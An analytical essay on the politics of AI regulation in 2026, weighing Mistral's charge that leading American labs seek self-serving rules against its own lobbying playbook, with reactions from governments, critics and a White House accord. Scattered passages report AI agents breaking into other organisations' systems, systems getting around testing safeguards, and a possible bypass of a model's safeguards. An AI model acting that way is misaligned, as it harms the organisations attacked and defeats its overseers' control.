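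A model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as presenting a systemic risk unless its developer persuades the Commission otherwise. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Mistral Large 4 is probably in this group. Mistral trained it for roughly two months on 4,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, according to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. If each chip can perform 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second and the training used 40% of that, the total is

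4,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 5.2 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 2 × 10^25 operations.

The figure might double with less precise arithmetic, which runs faster. Either way, Large 4 is above the European threshold and well below the 10^26 threshold in the American state laws.

The exemption for open-source models is therefore unlikely to help Mistral here, since it does not cover models with systemic risk. Large 4 might not have qualified anyway. Franzen expected Mistral to release the model under its own licence, and under the Commission's guidelines a licence that excludes large users does not count as free and open-source.

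Under the code's chapter on safety, a signatory with such a model has to write a safety framework, send the Commission a report on the model's risks and normally let independent evaluators test it. Mistral has already accepted duties in Europe that resemble several of those Anthropic wants in the United States. If Congress adopted Anthropic's version, Mistral could build on its existing work, so the extra cost would be smaller than one would think from its complaint. The largest difference is the power to block a release in advance, which matters most to a company that publishes its weights.

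Mistral also tested Large 4 before publishing it. It offered a preview on 6 October and planned about three weeks of trials with developers, cybersecurity specialists and government authorities. That is close to the 30 days that Hassabis proposed for testing in the United States, but Mistral chose the testers and could have ignored them. It kept training the model during the trials, so the testers may have had little time with the final version.

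### The measures Mistral wants

In April 2026 Mistral published a playbook of 22 measures for European AI. Many would help almost any technology company in Europe, such as a work visa processed within 15 working days, or shared computing power for students. Others favour companies under European control:

| Measure | What Mistral proposes | Effect on American rivals |
|---|---|---|
| EU institutions | Use European AI, and justify any exception | Lose sales |
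| Public procurement | Prefer European-controlled bidders in strategic sectors | Lose sales |
| Tax credit | 20% for businesses that adopt certified European AI infrastructure, 30% for small ones | Become relatively more expensive |
| Training in the EU | Use only certified European infrastructure above a compute threshold | Cloud companies lose customers |
| Environmental reports | Require them of AI providers earning over €500 million that want public contracts | Bear the cost first |
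| Copyright levy | Charge all commercial model providers a share of revenue, and shield them from lawsuits over training on web content | Pay and benefit like Mistral |

The procurement preference could be worth the most. Mistral puts public purchasing in the EU at €2 trillion a year. Spending 0.1% of that on AI from European suppliers would come to €2 billion, twice Mistral's most ambitious revenue target for 2026. To qualify, a bidder would need to have its seat and substantial operations in the EU and be free of control from outside it. Public bodies could still buy from others when no suitable European product existed, in an emergency, or when their systems required it. The test suits Mistral because it is based on control, not ownership, so a European company with large foreign shareholders could still qualify.

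The rule on training comes closest to raising rivals' costs. Few American developers train their largest models in the EU, so it would have little effect on OpenAI or Anthropic. It would hurt Amazon, Microsoft and Google as sellers of computing power, and it could hurt European start-ups that rent from them, which would have to move to a certified European provider that might charge more. Mistral has its own data centres in Europe and sells computing power to others, so the rule would cost it little and bring it customers. The rule passes Salop and colleagues' test for whether a rule could plausibly be self-serving.

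Mistral also wants public buyers of computing infrastructure to favour models that are "open-source or dual-licensed". A dual licence lets most people use a model freely while some companies pay, which is roughly how Mistral licenses some of its own models. In the playbook, Mistral is therefore doing what it accused others of, proposing a standard that resembles its own existing practice.

The proposal for environmental reports includes another familiar device, an exemption for companies with less than €500 million in revenue. Mistral was below that threshold when it published the playbook and its American competitors were not, but it expected to pass it soon, so the exemption would not have protected it for long. The calculation method would benefit Mistral for longer. Providers would have to count emissions from the electricity they actually used, and could not offset them by buying certificates.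 Mistral trains in France, where most electricity is nuclear and low in carbon. The method is also more accurate, so there is a good public reason for it even though it favours Mistral.

Because the copyright levy is proportional to revenue, it is fairer to small competitors than a fixed cost would be. The main losers might be writers and publishers, who could no longer sue over training on material from the web. The money would go to a fund for new work and the cultural sector, not necessarily to the people whose work the companies used.

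Some of Mistral's requests concern the AI Act itself. It wants the EU to remove overlaps with other digital laws, "define systemic-risk thresholds", and apply no new rule until the standards and guidelines for it are ready. The last request would make the delay it sought in 2025 a general principle. That would be reasonable if officials always finished on time, but companies help to write technical standards and could gain by working slowly. Raising the systemic-risk threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 training operations would probably exempt Large 4 from the stricter duties. Anthropic disclosed in December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so they would be exempt too.

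### Openness and the cloud companies

Mistral pursued similar aims in November 2025 by joining Mozilla, Hugging Face and others in an open letter with 44 signatories. According to MLex's *Mozilla, Mistral AI, others say openness should be core* (2025), they asked European governments for more funding, access to open data and fairer procurement, among other things. Open technology benefits many groups besides Mistral. The signatories included non-profit groups with no models to sell, and Chinese developers and any American company that publishes its model weights could also gain. A preference for openness therefore favours Mistral much less than a preference for European control.

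On 24 February 2026 Mensch met Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner. Comte and Crofts (2026), citing the official summary, report that the meeting was mainly about competition policy and the Digital Markets Act, a law that restrains very large technology companies. Mensch said it was difficult to compete with the big cloud companies, and that access to enough electricity and good data was essential. The Commission was investigating whether to extend the law to the cloud businesses of Amazon and Microsoft. Doing so would burden two of Mistral's cloud competitors without burdening Mistral.

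Mistral's proposal is not a bad idea just because Mistral would benefit. Competition law exists to restrain dominant companies, and France's competition authority had also warned that access to energy could become a barrier for smaller companies. But Mistral was citing the public interest to ask officials to regulate its largest competitors, and it would profit if they did. Anthropic could say nearly the same of its own proposals, except that they would also apply to Anthropic.

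### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June

Mensch told the French parliament in May 2026 that Europe had about two years to build its own AI infrastructure or become a "vassal state". The United States government gave him an example on 12 June, when it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to FrenchWeb's *Washington interdit Mythos 5* (2026). Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) reported that Anthropic believed officials had learned of a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards. Access returned on 1 July.

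Banks, law firms and public agencies had been using the models, and many European organisations had wanted to use Mythos to find weaknesses in their software before criminals did. Clubic's *Scandalisé par les restrictions des modèles Fable 5 et Mythos 5* (2026) described France's advisory council on AI as alarmed by the threat of another "kill switch". France said it would speed up the rollout of a tool for civil servants based on Mistral's models, according to 商傳媒's *美國限 Anthropic AI 促歐洲自主 Mistral AI 估值上看200億* (2026), a digest of foreign reports. Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu said France needed its own tools.

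In an interview for *Europe’s AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?* (Nolan, 2026), Mensch called the episode "a validation" of what Mistral had been telling its customers. He was right about the risk, but Mistral itself relies on American chips and, to some extent, American cloud services, both of which export controls could also reach. A customer that has already downloaded an open-weight model is safer, because nobody can switch off its copy.

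The suspension gave Mistral two conflicting interests. Mistral gains customers if American regulation makes American models less reliable for foreigners. A law that let the US government block or reverse releases, as Anthropic proposed, could cause more suspensions like June's. Mistral would then benefit, at least in Europe, from a rule it opposed. But Nolan reports that about 40% of Mistral's revenue came from the United States and other places outside Europe, and the same law might apply to Mistral there too.

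### Investors and valuation

Investors were willing to value Mistral at nearly double the previous year's figure before the suspension order, so the timing does not support reports that connected its rising valuation with the suspension. *Mistral is in funding talks at a €20bn valuation* (Dina, 2026) is dated early in the afternoon of 12 June, before the order. The final valuation, above €21 billion, was only slightly higher, so the suspension may have added a little.

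Mistral closed the funding round on 8 September, a week before its statement. Investors had valued it at €11.7 billion in September 2025. Its new valuation was still only about a fortieth of the valuation OpenAI and Anthropic each hoped for when they listed their shares. A company that raises money by promising to catch up has a strong interest in opposing a slowdown, and Mistral's new investors had just paid for more computing power.

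Two of the investors had other connections to the dispute. Nvidia, which supplies Mistral's chips, owns a stake, and its chief executive had opposed Hassabis's plan for a standards body. *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the round's leaders included the Scaleup Europe Fund, which the European Commission set up with about €5 billion to help large technology companies raise money at home. This connection is more troubling than Nvidia's because the Commission also enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, so it now supervises a company in which its own fund has invested. A private firm, EQT, manages the fund, which puts some distance between the two roles, but Mistral would have reason to complain if OpenAI's main regulator had set up a fund that bought shares in OpenAI.

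### How far behind Mistral is

When Mistral presented Large 4 in October, the testing company Artificial Analysis gave the preview a score of 38 on its general index, the best result for any model from outside the United States and China. However, *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) found that it was behind open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. Large 4 also cost more than four times as much per task as open models of similar ability.

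The finished version, published on 29 October, was considerably better. Mistral reported that it scored 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, up from 28% for the preview (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). That tied with Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which many had considered the best open model. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, and Anthropic released newer models in November.

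Mistral credited the improvement to three more weeks of reinforcement learning. A gain of 13 percentage points in that time supports Mensch's claim that Mistral can move quickly, although the first weeks of such training often bring the easiest gains. It also shows how a general slowdown could hurt Mistral, which would have published a model well behind GLM-5.3 if it had been forced to stop training for those three weeks.

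Competition from China helps explain why Mistral asks for a European preference and not only for openness. FrenchWeb observed that, with strong open models coming from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, publishing weights is no longer enough to set Mistral apart, though being European still is. Mistral had accused its competitors of marketing through fear, but it also did some of that itself. Pierre Stock, its vice president of science, questioned whether businesses could trust Chinese models, and said that someone could alter a model to leak a company's secrets. This is a real danger, but in principle it applies to any model, including Mistral's, and Nolan reports no evidence from Stock that a Chinese developer had done it. In July, Mensch similarly suggested that providers of closed models use what they learn from customers to choose which of them to compete with, and Stan noted that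 Mensch offered no evidence.

### What an interest can and cannot show

Because Mistral stood to gain from its accusation, the fact that it made one tells an outsider little. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the leading companies designed rules to favour themselves and that they did not. Suppose also that Mistral would accuse them 90% of the time if they had, and 75% of the time if they had not. After hearing the accusation, that person should raise the probability from 50% to

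0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.75) ≈ 55%.

If a disinterested observer would make the accusation 60% of the time when it was true and only 10% of the time when it was false, the same calculation gives 86%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Mistral's interest makes its accusation weaker evidence than a neutral expert's, without making it evidence against the claim. The probability would fall below 50% only if Mistral were more likely to make the accusation when it was false than when it was true, and nothing in its record suggests that.

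Mistral's accusation could be true even if Mistral is hypocritical. If Mistral sought rules that favoured European companies, OpenAI and Anthropic could still have sought rules that favoured the leading AI companies. Mistral's playbook makes the general suspicion of AI companies' motives more plausible, because it shows how naturally an AI company comes to believe that measures helping its own sales are in the public interest. Mistral may well believe in what it proposes, as Amodei may believe in Anthropic's proposals.

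A competitor is also among the few outsiders with the knowledge and motive to find where a proposed rule would hurt smaller developers. If officials ignored interested parties, they would hear from almost nobody who had trained a large model. They can use Mistral's objections without trusting Mistral if each one identifies something they can check, such as a threshold, a seat on a board or the cost of an audit. Mistral's statement of 15 September included no such specifics.

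## How other companies, experts and governments responded

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not appear to have replied publicly to Mistral. Loeve and colleagues, reporting three days after the statement, quoted no response from any of them. Staying silent was probably sensible, because Mistral had named no company and any that replied would have seemed to recognise itself in the description.

The closest thing to a reply was Amodei's second essay on pacing, published on 30 November. He wrote that Anthropic had at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. This is a better answer to a charge of greed than to Mistral's accusation, because a company can give up revenue and still prefer rules that benefit it. His August reply to American investors, which cited the exemptions for small companies, addressed the accusation more directly,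 but he made it a month before Mistral spoke.

OpenAI's conduct also partly counters Mistral's accusation. Altman said on 29 September that the company would put off its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, so the delay may have cost it less than it seemed to.

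Basu adds that on the day of Mensch's "negligence" interview, the New York Times reported that OpenAI staff had raised safety concerns long before the company's agents attacked anyone, and that senior managers had dismissed those concerns. This supports Mensch's charge of negligence, but it is not evidence about whether OpenAI wanted rules that would hurt Mistral.

Many others objected to the calls for a slowdown and new rules, but they disagreed about how much regulation there should be. Those who think the danger is imaginary want no rules at all, while those who distrust the companies may want stricter ones.

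### Doubts about the danger

At a conference in Los Angeles on 14 September, Jensen Huang of Nvidia called the warnings "irresponsible" and said the prediction that AI could destroy humanity "is not grounded on science", according to The Straits Times. President Trump, who telephoned Huang while Huang was on stage, dismissed such warnings as "hoaxes". Constantin reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, warned of a "coordinated campaign" of fearmongering.

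Huang has a point, because there is no accepted method for calculating the chance that AI kills everyone. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic was giving his own judgement when he put it above 10% within ten years. But Huang cannot show that the chance is negligible either, for the same reason. If it is 1%, a tenth of Hubinger's figure, the expected loss is 80 million of the roughly eight billion people alive, which would justify a good deal of caution. A sceptic can reply that multiplying a small invented probability by a very large number makes almost any imagined catastrophe look urgent. That reply is weaker here than for a purely imaginary danger, because AI agents had already broken into other organisations' systems against their developers' intentions.

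Nvidia would probably sell fewer chips if developers slowed down, so Huang had as much commercial interest in dismissing the danger as Anthropic was said to have in exaggerating it. He was also more dismissive than Mistral, in which Nvidia owns a stake. Mistral accepted that agents could do serious damage but disagreed about what to do.

### Doubts about slowing down

Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, wrote on X that it was "not time to slow down but to accelerate", even though OpenAI's agents had attacked his company two months earlier. He also endorsed Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators. The two positions are compatible, because evaluators inside OpenAI might have objected when the company resumed its tests in July, and that would not have required any other developer to wait. Acceleration also suits Hugging Face's business, which depends on people sharing new models.

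Germany's digital affairs ministry told Reuters that stopping AI development was unrealistic because Europe needed digital sovereignty, the ability to rely on technology it controls. Amodei's plan did not go that far. Daniel Abbou, who heads the German AI industry association, called the debate "irrelevant" for European companies because they first had to catch up. But if they are so far behind that a limit on frontier models would not apply to them, the limit would give them time to catch up, and they should welcome it.

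Several people who thought the proposal was mistaken also suspected the motives behind it. The French finance minister, Roland Lescure, said the American companies wanted to make everyone behind them slow down "so they can stay in first place". Technology investors quoted by AFP had said much the same of Anthropic. At an event in Paris, Raphael Auphan, chief operating officer of the Swiss privacy software company Proton, called the American companies' moves "totally self-serving" and said they wanted to keep customers dependent on their services.

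Auphan's version, that a slowdown would keep European customers dependent, holds only if the slowdown also held back the alternatives. It would not take away the open models those customers can already download. Lescure's government has an indirect stake in Mistral. The number of people who voiced the suspicion adds only limited weight, because none of them is reported to have had inside information and they had all drawn the same conclusion about the author's motives from the same essay. David Sacks asked the companies to stop pretending that their motivation was "purely altruistic", and even many of their supporters could accept that it was not.

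### Aidan Gomez and the word "cartel"

In *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, made the fullest argument against the companies. Cohere published the essay on 13 September, the day after Amodei's and two days before Mistral's statement.

Gomez began by accepting much of the case for safety. Cohere's systems run inside banks, telecommunications networks and defence ministries, where a failure can hurt people far beyond the customer. He pointed out that a model able to find weaknesses in its user's code can find them in anybody else's, and said that attacks were getting cheaper faster than defences were improving. He therefore agreed that AI needed guardrails, but disputed who would write them, who could take part and whose interests they would protect.

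He then objected that a few dominant Silicon Valley companies wanted both to set safety standards for the whole world and to decide how fast the technology advanced. He argued that they were using fear to ask for an exemption from competition law, which made them "a cartel by any other name". He wanted standards based on scientific evidence instead. His case is more specific than Mistral's because he objected to the same companies controlling both the standards and the pace.

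Gomez cited the history of credit rating agencies as evidence. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission needed reliable bond ratings for its rules on how much capital financial firms must hold, so it recognised three rating agencies. It never published criteria for others to qualify. The agencies' customers were the companies whose bonds they rated. Twenty-five years later, Gomez wrote, there were still only three, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis.

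The SEC recognised several more rating agencies in the 1980s and early 1990s, but mergers then brought the number back to three. Newcomers had to guess at the criteria for recognition. To avoid the same problem, the Standards Authority planned by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google should publish what an auditor must do to qualify, if it approves auditors. That may not be enough, since Congress created a formal application process for rating agencies in 2006 and the same three still dominate the market.

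The rating agencies were powerful because a regulator had written their judgements into its rules, but no government had given the Standards Authority such a role. If one did, Gomez's warning would fully apply.

His other example is from Europe, where carmakers obtained an exemption from competition law for their dealer networks in 1985. They had argued that cars were complex and safety-critical, so manufacturers should control who was qualified to sell and service them. This is closer to Amodei's request, which was also for an exemption on safety grounds. But carmakers still compete with each other when they make agreements with their dealers. Amodei wanted competitors to make agreements with one another, which competition authorities generally treat as more dangerous. His request was narrower, however, because it was for a waiver covering certain safety conversations, while the European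 exemption covered an entire system of sales and repairs.

Neither of Gomez's examples is a cartel in the usual sense of competitors agreeing to raise prices or limit output, and only the plan to pace development together resembles one. Information Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (2026) reports that Zack Kass, who used to work at OpenAI, made a similar comparison but also called coordination on safety "a very hard problem". Cartels are hard to coordinate too. Hoffman's *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely* (2026) compares AI companies with the countries that coordinate their oil production. Hoffman doubted that the companies could do the same, because Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not want to take part and technology executives are fierce competitors. A large developer that stayed outside could take the members' customers while they waited, which makes both a lasting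 cartel and a lasting voluntary slowdown less likely.

Like Mistral, Cohere profits from distrust of American developers, selling itself as a sovereign alternative. When the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models in June, Cohere saw "huge" interest from potential customers, according to Riehl (2026), in *Cohere sees “huge” inbound after the US blocks Anthropic’s latest models*. A month later, Cohere signed an open letter from Huang in support of open-weight models. Nichols (2026), in *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*, noted that AI's biggest companies had signed, except for Anthropic. Anthropic's absence could reflect hostility to competitors that release open models, or equally the safety concern that nobody can recall an open model once it is released.

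Gomez, like Mensch, takes present dangers more seriously than predictions of the end of humanity. Kervin (2026) reports in *AI companies need to show their work* that Gomez challenged doomsday predictions at the Canadian conference ALL IN a few days after his essay appeared. Someone who shares his view will see little reason to give competitors unusual legal freedom, because ordinary security rules can deal with much of the danger they believe in.

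### Who would pay and choose the inspectors

Kristian Kersting, a German professor, called Amodei's proposals regulatory capture. He told Reuters that if a few large companies could define the danger, pick the inspectors and escape competition law, "that is no longer genuine regulation". This was a fair objection to the voluntary steps proposed in September, but it applies much less to the legislation Amodei outlined in November, which would give officials the final decision.

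Dave Karpf, an American critic who has long analysed technology executives' manifestos, thinks Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes, but doubted that good intentions made any difference. He found that every proposal in the September essay would benefit Anthropic, and he expected the company to revise any that got in its way. In particular, Amodei wanted the government to require all developers to adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already did. Karpf's account is more plausible than a deliberate plot. A chief executive who sincerely believes his company's practices are right will naturally propose them for everybody, and his competitors will bear most of the cost of changing.

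Karpf's best argument is that evaluators who hope to be hired by Anthropic may hesitate to write a damaging report about it. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If an evaluator with the same skills works in Anthropic's office for $80,000, they will eventually apply for a job there. Paying evaluators as much as employees would remove the temptation, but Karpf expected the money to come from people with investments in Anthropic. One solution would be a public levy on all large developers, provided that the companies could not withhold the money from evaluators they disliked.

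Karpf compared the likely result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He used the case to show what happens to monitoring without government enforcement, but American law already required Enron to have an outside auditor. The requirement failed because Enron chose and paid Andersen, and nobody checked Andersen's work closely enough. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a board to inspect auditors. Making embedded evaluators compulsory, as Amodei proposed in November, would therefore solve only part of the problem unless someone also supervised the evaluators.

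Karpf also cited the writer SE Gyges, who argued that METR was too small and too dependent to be a meaningful check, because Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. METR's November report is mixed evidence. It embarrassed Anthropic, but it was heavily redacted, which is roughly what Gyges would have predicted.

Hanley and Rao called the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, but they also set out a way to structure safety talks between the companies until Washington took the lead. Karpf pointed to Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who had said that the commission could do much more to enforce existing rules and hold AI companies liable for harm. An advantage of liability is that the companies don't have to help write the rules, but courts usually act after the harm, which is too late for the disasters that Amodei fears most.

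### Answers to the charge of self-interest

Supporters of a slowdown who did not work for the leading companies mostly argued that the danger was real and seldom discussed Anthropic's motives, but two gave reasons that bear on the charge. One of them, Jeremy Kahn of Fortune, had argued in August that nearly all safety rules cost small businesses relatively more than large ones, and that the public accepts this for food. By this reasoning, Anthropic might gain from the rules, but that is not a good enough reason to reject them. The argument holds if the rules prevent enough harm, which Huang doubts.

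Lifland of the AI Futures Project preferred officials' judgement, even if flawed, to the companies' own. If Anthropic and OpenAI are as self-interested as Mistral believes, the public has a greater need for someone who can overrule them. Critics could accept this argument and still oppose the exemption and the industry's standards body, because neither gives an outsider that power.

Amodei does not deny that commercial motives matter, because his "race to the top" relies on them. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he wrote, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is marketing, but it can still improve safety. It is less useful for practices that recruits and customers cannot see, such as how carefully a company monitors its internal tests.

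### The call by 21 governments

On 21 September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission asked for compulsory rules. Their statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of Finland, described AI as extremely powerful and potentially very beneficial, but said its rapid development posed serious risks if governments and developers managed it badly. The leaders cited recent cases of capable systems getting around testing safeguards and exploiting vulnerabilities, rather than forecasts of extinction.

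World leaders called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a shared system for reporting incidents, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). They also raised the possibility of an international institution, perhaps backed by the United Nations. The Dutch government published their statement on 22 September, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

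The statement weakens the idea that only incumbents seeking an advantage would ask for strict rules at such a moment, because most of these governments have no leading AI company to protect. They would also give up little, since testing would mainly burden developers in other countries. The request gives Gomez much of what he asked for, because public authorities, rather than a few American companies, would decide what developers had to do. Mistral might like it less, as mandatory testing could cover its own models.

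The European Commission had another reason to sign. A few days earlier, its president, Ursula von der Leyen, had said that the EU's existing rules put it in a position to shape global efforts against the risks. If other countries adopted something like the AI Act, European officials would gain influence and European companies would already know how to comply.

An international body could do little without the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) shows that the American president was far from wanting one. But his position on China was not entirely consistent, as Amodei praised the White House in his November essay for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

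### The White House accord

Trump preferred to let the companies regulate themselves. On 29 September he and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name comes from an order he signed the same day, in which he wanted federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*).

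Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that a company training and deploying frontier models should have:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from getting into systems in unintended ways.
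2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

If OpenAI executives did dismiss warnings from their own staff, as the New York Times reported that day, the board committee might have made a difference, because it would have heard from staff directly and could have overruled the executives. The ban on unintended access also addressed real failures. By then Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude getting into other organisations' systems, up from three in July, and Meta had disclosed an incident of its own.

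The accord created no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". A company that ignored its promises would risk criticism and perhaps a stricter law later, since the signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to put the measures into laws or regulations. Sacks treated the problem as largely solved and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility", but Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start".

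The accord's four layers do not limit how fast a company may improve its models. Huang could therefore sign two weeks after calling the warnings irresponsible, and Zuckerberg could sign without joining a slowdown. The safety measures did not require anyone to believe that a catastrophe was approaching. Amodei got the outside evaluators he wanted, but not the limits on the pace of development that he had wanted more.

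The accord did little to answer the complaint about who was in charge. The six companies agreed, now with the president's approval, to meet regularly and set AI safety standards, which is close to what Gomez had called a cartel. Mistral and Cohere were not among them. The signatories included all four companies that customers had sued eleven days earlier for coordinating, and the accord gave them no exemption from antitrust law. Discussing auditing at these meetings would be legally safer for them than discussing the speed of development.

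The accord did not bind Mistral either, but a law based on it could be expensive for a smaller developer. A company with thousands of employees can easily separate the people who run its controls from those who check them, and its board probably already has independent directors. A company of about 1,000 people can manage this with some effort, while one of thirty would struggle. Congress could address this with a size threshold, as the state laws do.

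Trump had earlier dismissed warnings about AI as hoaxes, but the accord he signed treated biological threats and hacking by AI models as risks worth controlling. His view of regulation changed much less. He had resisted calls for new safety rules and still wanted AI companies to police themselves. Accepting some of the danger while resisting new rules put him closer to Mistral's position than to Anthropic's.

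### Mistral and its competitors sign the Paris Call

In November Mistral signed a safety pledge with some of the companies it had probably been accusing. President Emmanuel Macron's office published the pledge, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), on 9 November. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral all promised to have mechanisms for shutting their systems down, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

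Mistral had never said it opposed safety commitments, so signing did not contradict its statement. The invitation came from an elected government, which fits Mensch's view that companies should not define their own ethical framework. That government had also done the most to support Mistral, so refusing would have been awkward.

The promise is harder for Mistral to keep than for the others, because it cannot switch off copies of its models that people have already downloaded. A shutdown mechanism for an open model would have to be part of the software around the model, and anyone running their own copy could remove the mechanism. If governments later made the promise compulsory and applied it to every copy, Mistral would have agreed to a rule that favoured its competitors.

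The French safety group CeSIA said that the Paris Call lacked enforcement power. The governments' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Government of the Netherlands, said that no state, company or international organisation could manage all the risks alone. Gomez and Amodei could both agree with that, since it leaves open who should make the final decision when states, companies and international organisations disagree.
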